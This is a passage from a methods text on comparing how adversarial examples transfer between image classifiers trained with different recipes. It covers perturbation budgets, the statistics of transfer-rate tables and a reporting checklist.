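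The comparison needs varied target models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. The attacks ranked differently than in earlier tests, which had mostly used CNNs. A ranking of surrogate recipes could also change with the targets.

Many transfer studies use a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that changes this large can lower accuracy just by damaging the image, even if the models share no particular weakness, so their main test uses 4/255. They also run targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen wrong label. Targeted attacks at 4/255 are uninformative because most methods succeed almost 0% of the time. Adding random noise of the same size would be another simple check for general damage.

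Perturbations can differ in visibility even under the same L∞ budget. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks changed images more noticeably than PGD, according to five measures. The choice of surrogate could also affect how visible the changes are, so a comparison should report at least the average L2 length of the perturbations.

### Analysing a table of transfer rates

A transfer study with n models has n(n − 1) off-diagonal results, but they are not independent. For example, one unusually weak target shifts every result in its column. Treating each pair as a separate observation makes the conclusions look much more certain than they are.

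The size of the error is easy to estimate for a measure like SAT, which gives one score per pair. Suppose the score is the sum of an overall average, a contribution from each of the two models and some variation specific to the pair. If the model contributions have standard deviation $\sigma_u$ and the pair variation has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the variance of the average over all pairs is

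$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

With 22 models, as in the ResNet-50 recipe set of Hwang and colleagues, the standard error is 4.3 points if both standard deviations are 10 points. Treating the 231 pairs of models as independent would give 1.1 points, about a quarter of the correct value.

One solution is to estimate a separate effect for each surrogate and each target. If $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which examples from model i fool model j, a suitable regression is

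$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\mu+s_i+t_j+\beta\,m_{ij}+\gamma\,a_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here $s_i$ is model i's strength as a surrogate and $t_j$ is model j's vulnerability as a target. The terms $m_{ij}$ and $a_{ij}$ equal 1 if the two models share a recipe or an architecture, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The regression uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. A researcher can use it to test separately whether a recipe produces better surrogates (by comparing the values of s), whether it produces weaker targets (by comparing the values of t), and whether models with the same recipe fool each other unusually often (β). The analysis should still allow for correlation between the two results for each pair of models, one in each direction.

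Another solution is to resample whole models. The researcher draws n models at random with replacement, rebuilds the table from their pairs, excluding any pair of a model with itself, and recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which models happened to be in the study. Drawing separately within each recipe keeps the groups the same size. With only a few models per recipe, neither method gives a precise answer.

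The right unit to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about two specific recipes, it is the training run, with a different seed each time. For a claim about recipes in general, it is the recipe, because ten seeds of one recipe still provide only one example.

### Reporting checklist

A paper that compares recipes should report:

- whether it compares networks with the same recipe, with the best recipe for each, or as released
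- the full recipe of every network, including training data, teacher and pretrained weights, plus the exact name and library version of any downloaded weights
- the compute for each training run, the search for settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint
- the result for every combination of architecture and recipe, with the number of seeds and the variation between them
- clean accuracy, and robust accuracy over a range of budgets
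- all attack settings, evidence that more steps and restarts would not change the result, full AutoAttack results and a transfer check for gradient masking
- for transfer, the eligible images, the numerator and denominator, and each surrogate's success on itself
- the full transfer table in both directions, with matched and mismatched recipes
- uncertainty estimates that treat models, rather than pairs, as the independent units.
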